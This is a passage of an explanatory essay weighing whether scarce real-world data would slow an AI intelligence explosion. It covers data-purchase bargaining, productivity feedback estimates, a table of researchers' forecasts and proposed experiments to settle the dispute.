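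Davidson suggests two ways an AI company could get another company's data. It could pay more than the other company ever expected to earn from the data, perhaps in its own shares. Or it could train a version of its model that only the other company could use. Exclusive models would learn more slowly because they couldn't combine data from several companies, but Davidson thinks competition would force companies to adopt AI once a rival had. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

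A footnote in the Forethought version shows how sales might fail even if everyone could gain. Suppose the sandwich industry consists of Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, each making $1 a year. If all three sell their data to the AI company, the industry's yearly profit rises to $9. If only two sell, profit rises to $5, but the third company becomes the scarce supplier and takes $4 of it. Splitting the $9 equally would give each company $3, so each would do better as the only one to refuse. To prevent this, the AI company would have to offer each of them at least $4, or $12 in total, which is more than the data is worth.

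Davidson isn't sure how realistic this example is. It requires each company's data to be irreplaceable, and most bakeries couldn't hold out for long because an AI company could buy similar records from another bakery. TSMC would be in a much stronger position, since few companies know how to make the most advanced chips.

If Reed is right, companies like TSMC could influence the pace of AI progress. He thinks those who hold detailed records of real economic activity have far more power than they realise. He believes Ukraine is already using this power, and suggests Europe could too because of its long record in science and industry. A company with excellent factory data might have more influence than one with millions of customer profiles.

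AI developers could avoid some of these data holders by doing the work themselves. Reed suggests they might take over one industry at a time, or build factories and record their own workers. This would be slow and expensive, but it would reduce what other companies could charge for their data.

Patel has suggested that AI systems could also collect this experience while working for customers. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes him as expecting a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" if AI learns to learn on the job as humans do. Every copy would share what it had learned with the others, so AI could improve rapidly without further progress in algorithms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel adds that the benefit would probably diminish, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand much less. This version of the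 explosion would favour whichever AI company had enough customers willing to let it learn from their work.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham's team made a rough estimate of whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. They calculated that, for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual gain has been about 9%, or roughly 60% of that threshold. In the simplest version of their model, a 1% improvement would lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and eventually add up to 2.5%. Feedback this strong could speed up progress considerably without making it accelerate indefinitely.

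The 9% depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In one survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. The team find these figures hard to interpret but think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their calculation doesn't show whether data would become an obstacle, because it doesn't separately estimate how much AI ability would improve with more data. As evidence against a data bottleneck, they cite the finding by Ho's group that newer models needed less text, but that finding was fragile.

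In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper listed data, compute, and skills that help only with AI research among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

Some other obstacles may be more serious than data. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could very plausibly block the explosion, because some new algorithms work well only in very large training runs. He counts this as a compute problem, although those runs may also need more data. In a July report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell discusses the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert similarly expects adding more AI agents to produce more repetition and waste, so progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

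### What each side expects and when

Davidson, with Halperin and colleagues (2026), also simulated the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They found that fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors would lead within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in the model. They argue that obstacles don't change this if automation spreads quickly enough.

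| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Far better than the best humans at every mental task within a year of automating programming |
| Davidson, Forethought | Data problems probably no more than double the length of the explosion, and in competitive industries AI learns most work within a year after it |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years of automating software research and 5% of other work |
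| Reed, in Transformer | Data problems add several years |
| Other sceptics, according to Transformer | The necessary breakthroughs take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer |
| Cunningham's team | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but one is possible soon |

Most of these forecasts count from the point when AI has automated programming or AI research, so if missing data delayed that point by five years, Davidson could still be right about what follows. Reed also expects enormous change eventually, and is almost certain that the world will not look remotely normal in 50 years.

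Better evidence could come from experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes measuring how much of software progress comes from data and randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute. Patel and Han later began measuring data's contribution, but only for pretraining and with small models.

A different experiment could test the disagreement between Reed and Davidson. A developer could improve a learning method using only digital tasks, then stop changing it and give it 1,000 hours of recordings from a real job it had never encountered, such as running a warehouse. An older method would get the same recordings and compute. If the new method's advantage on digital tasks largely disappeared on this job, that would support Reed. If the advantage persisted on this job and several others, Davidson's plan to learn each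 job from a few months of recordings would look much more plausible.
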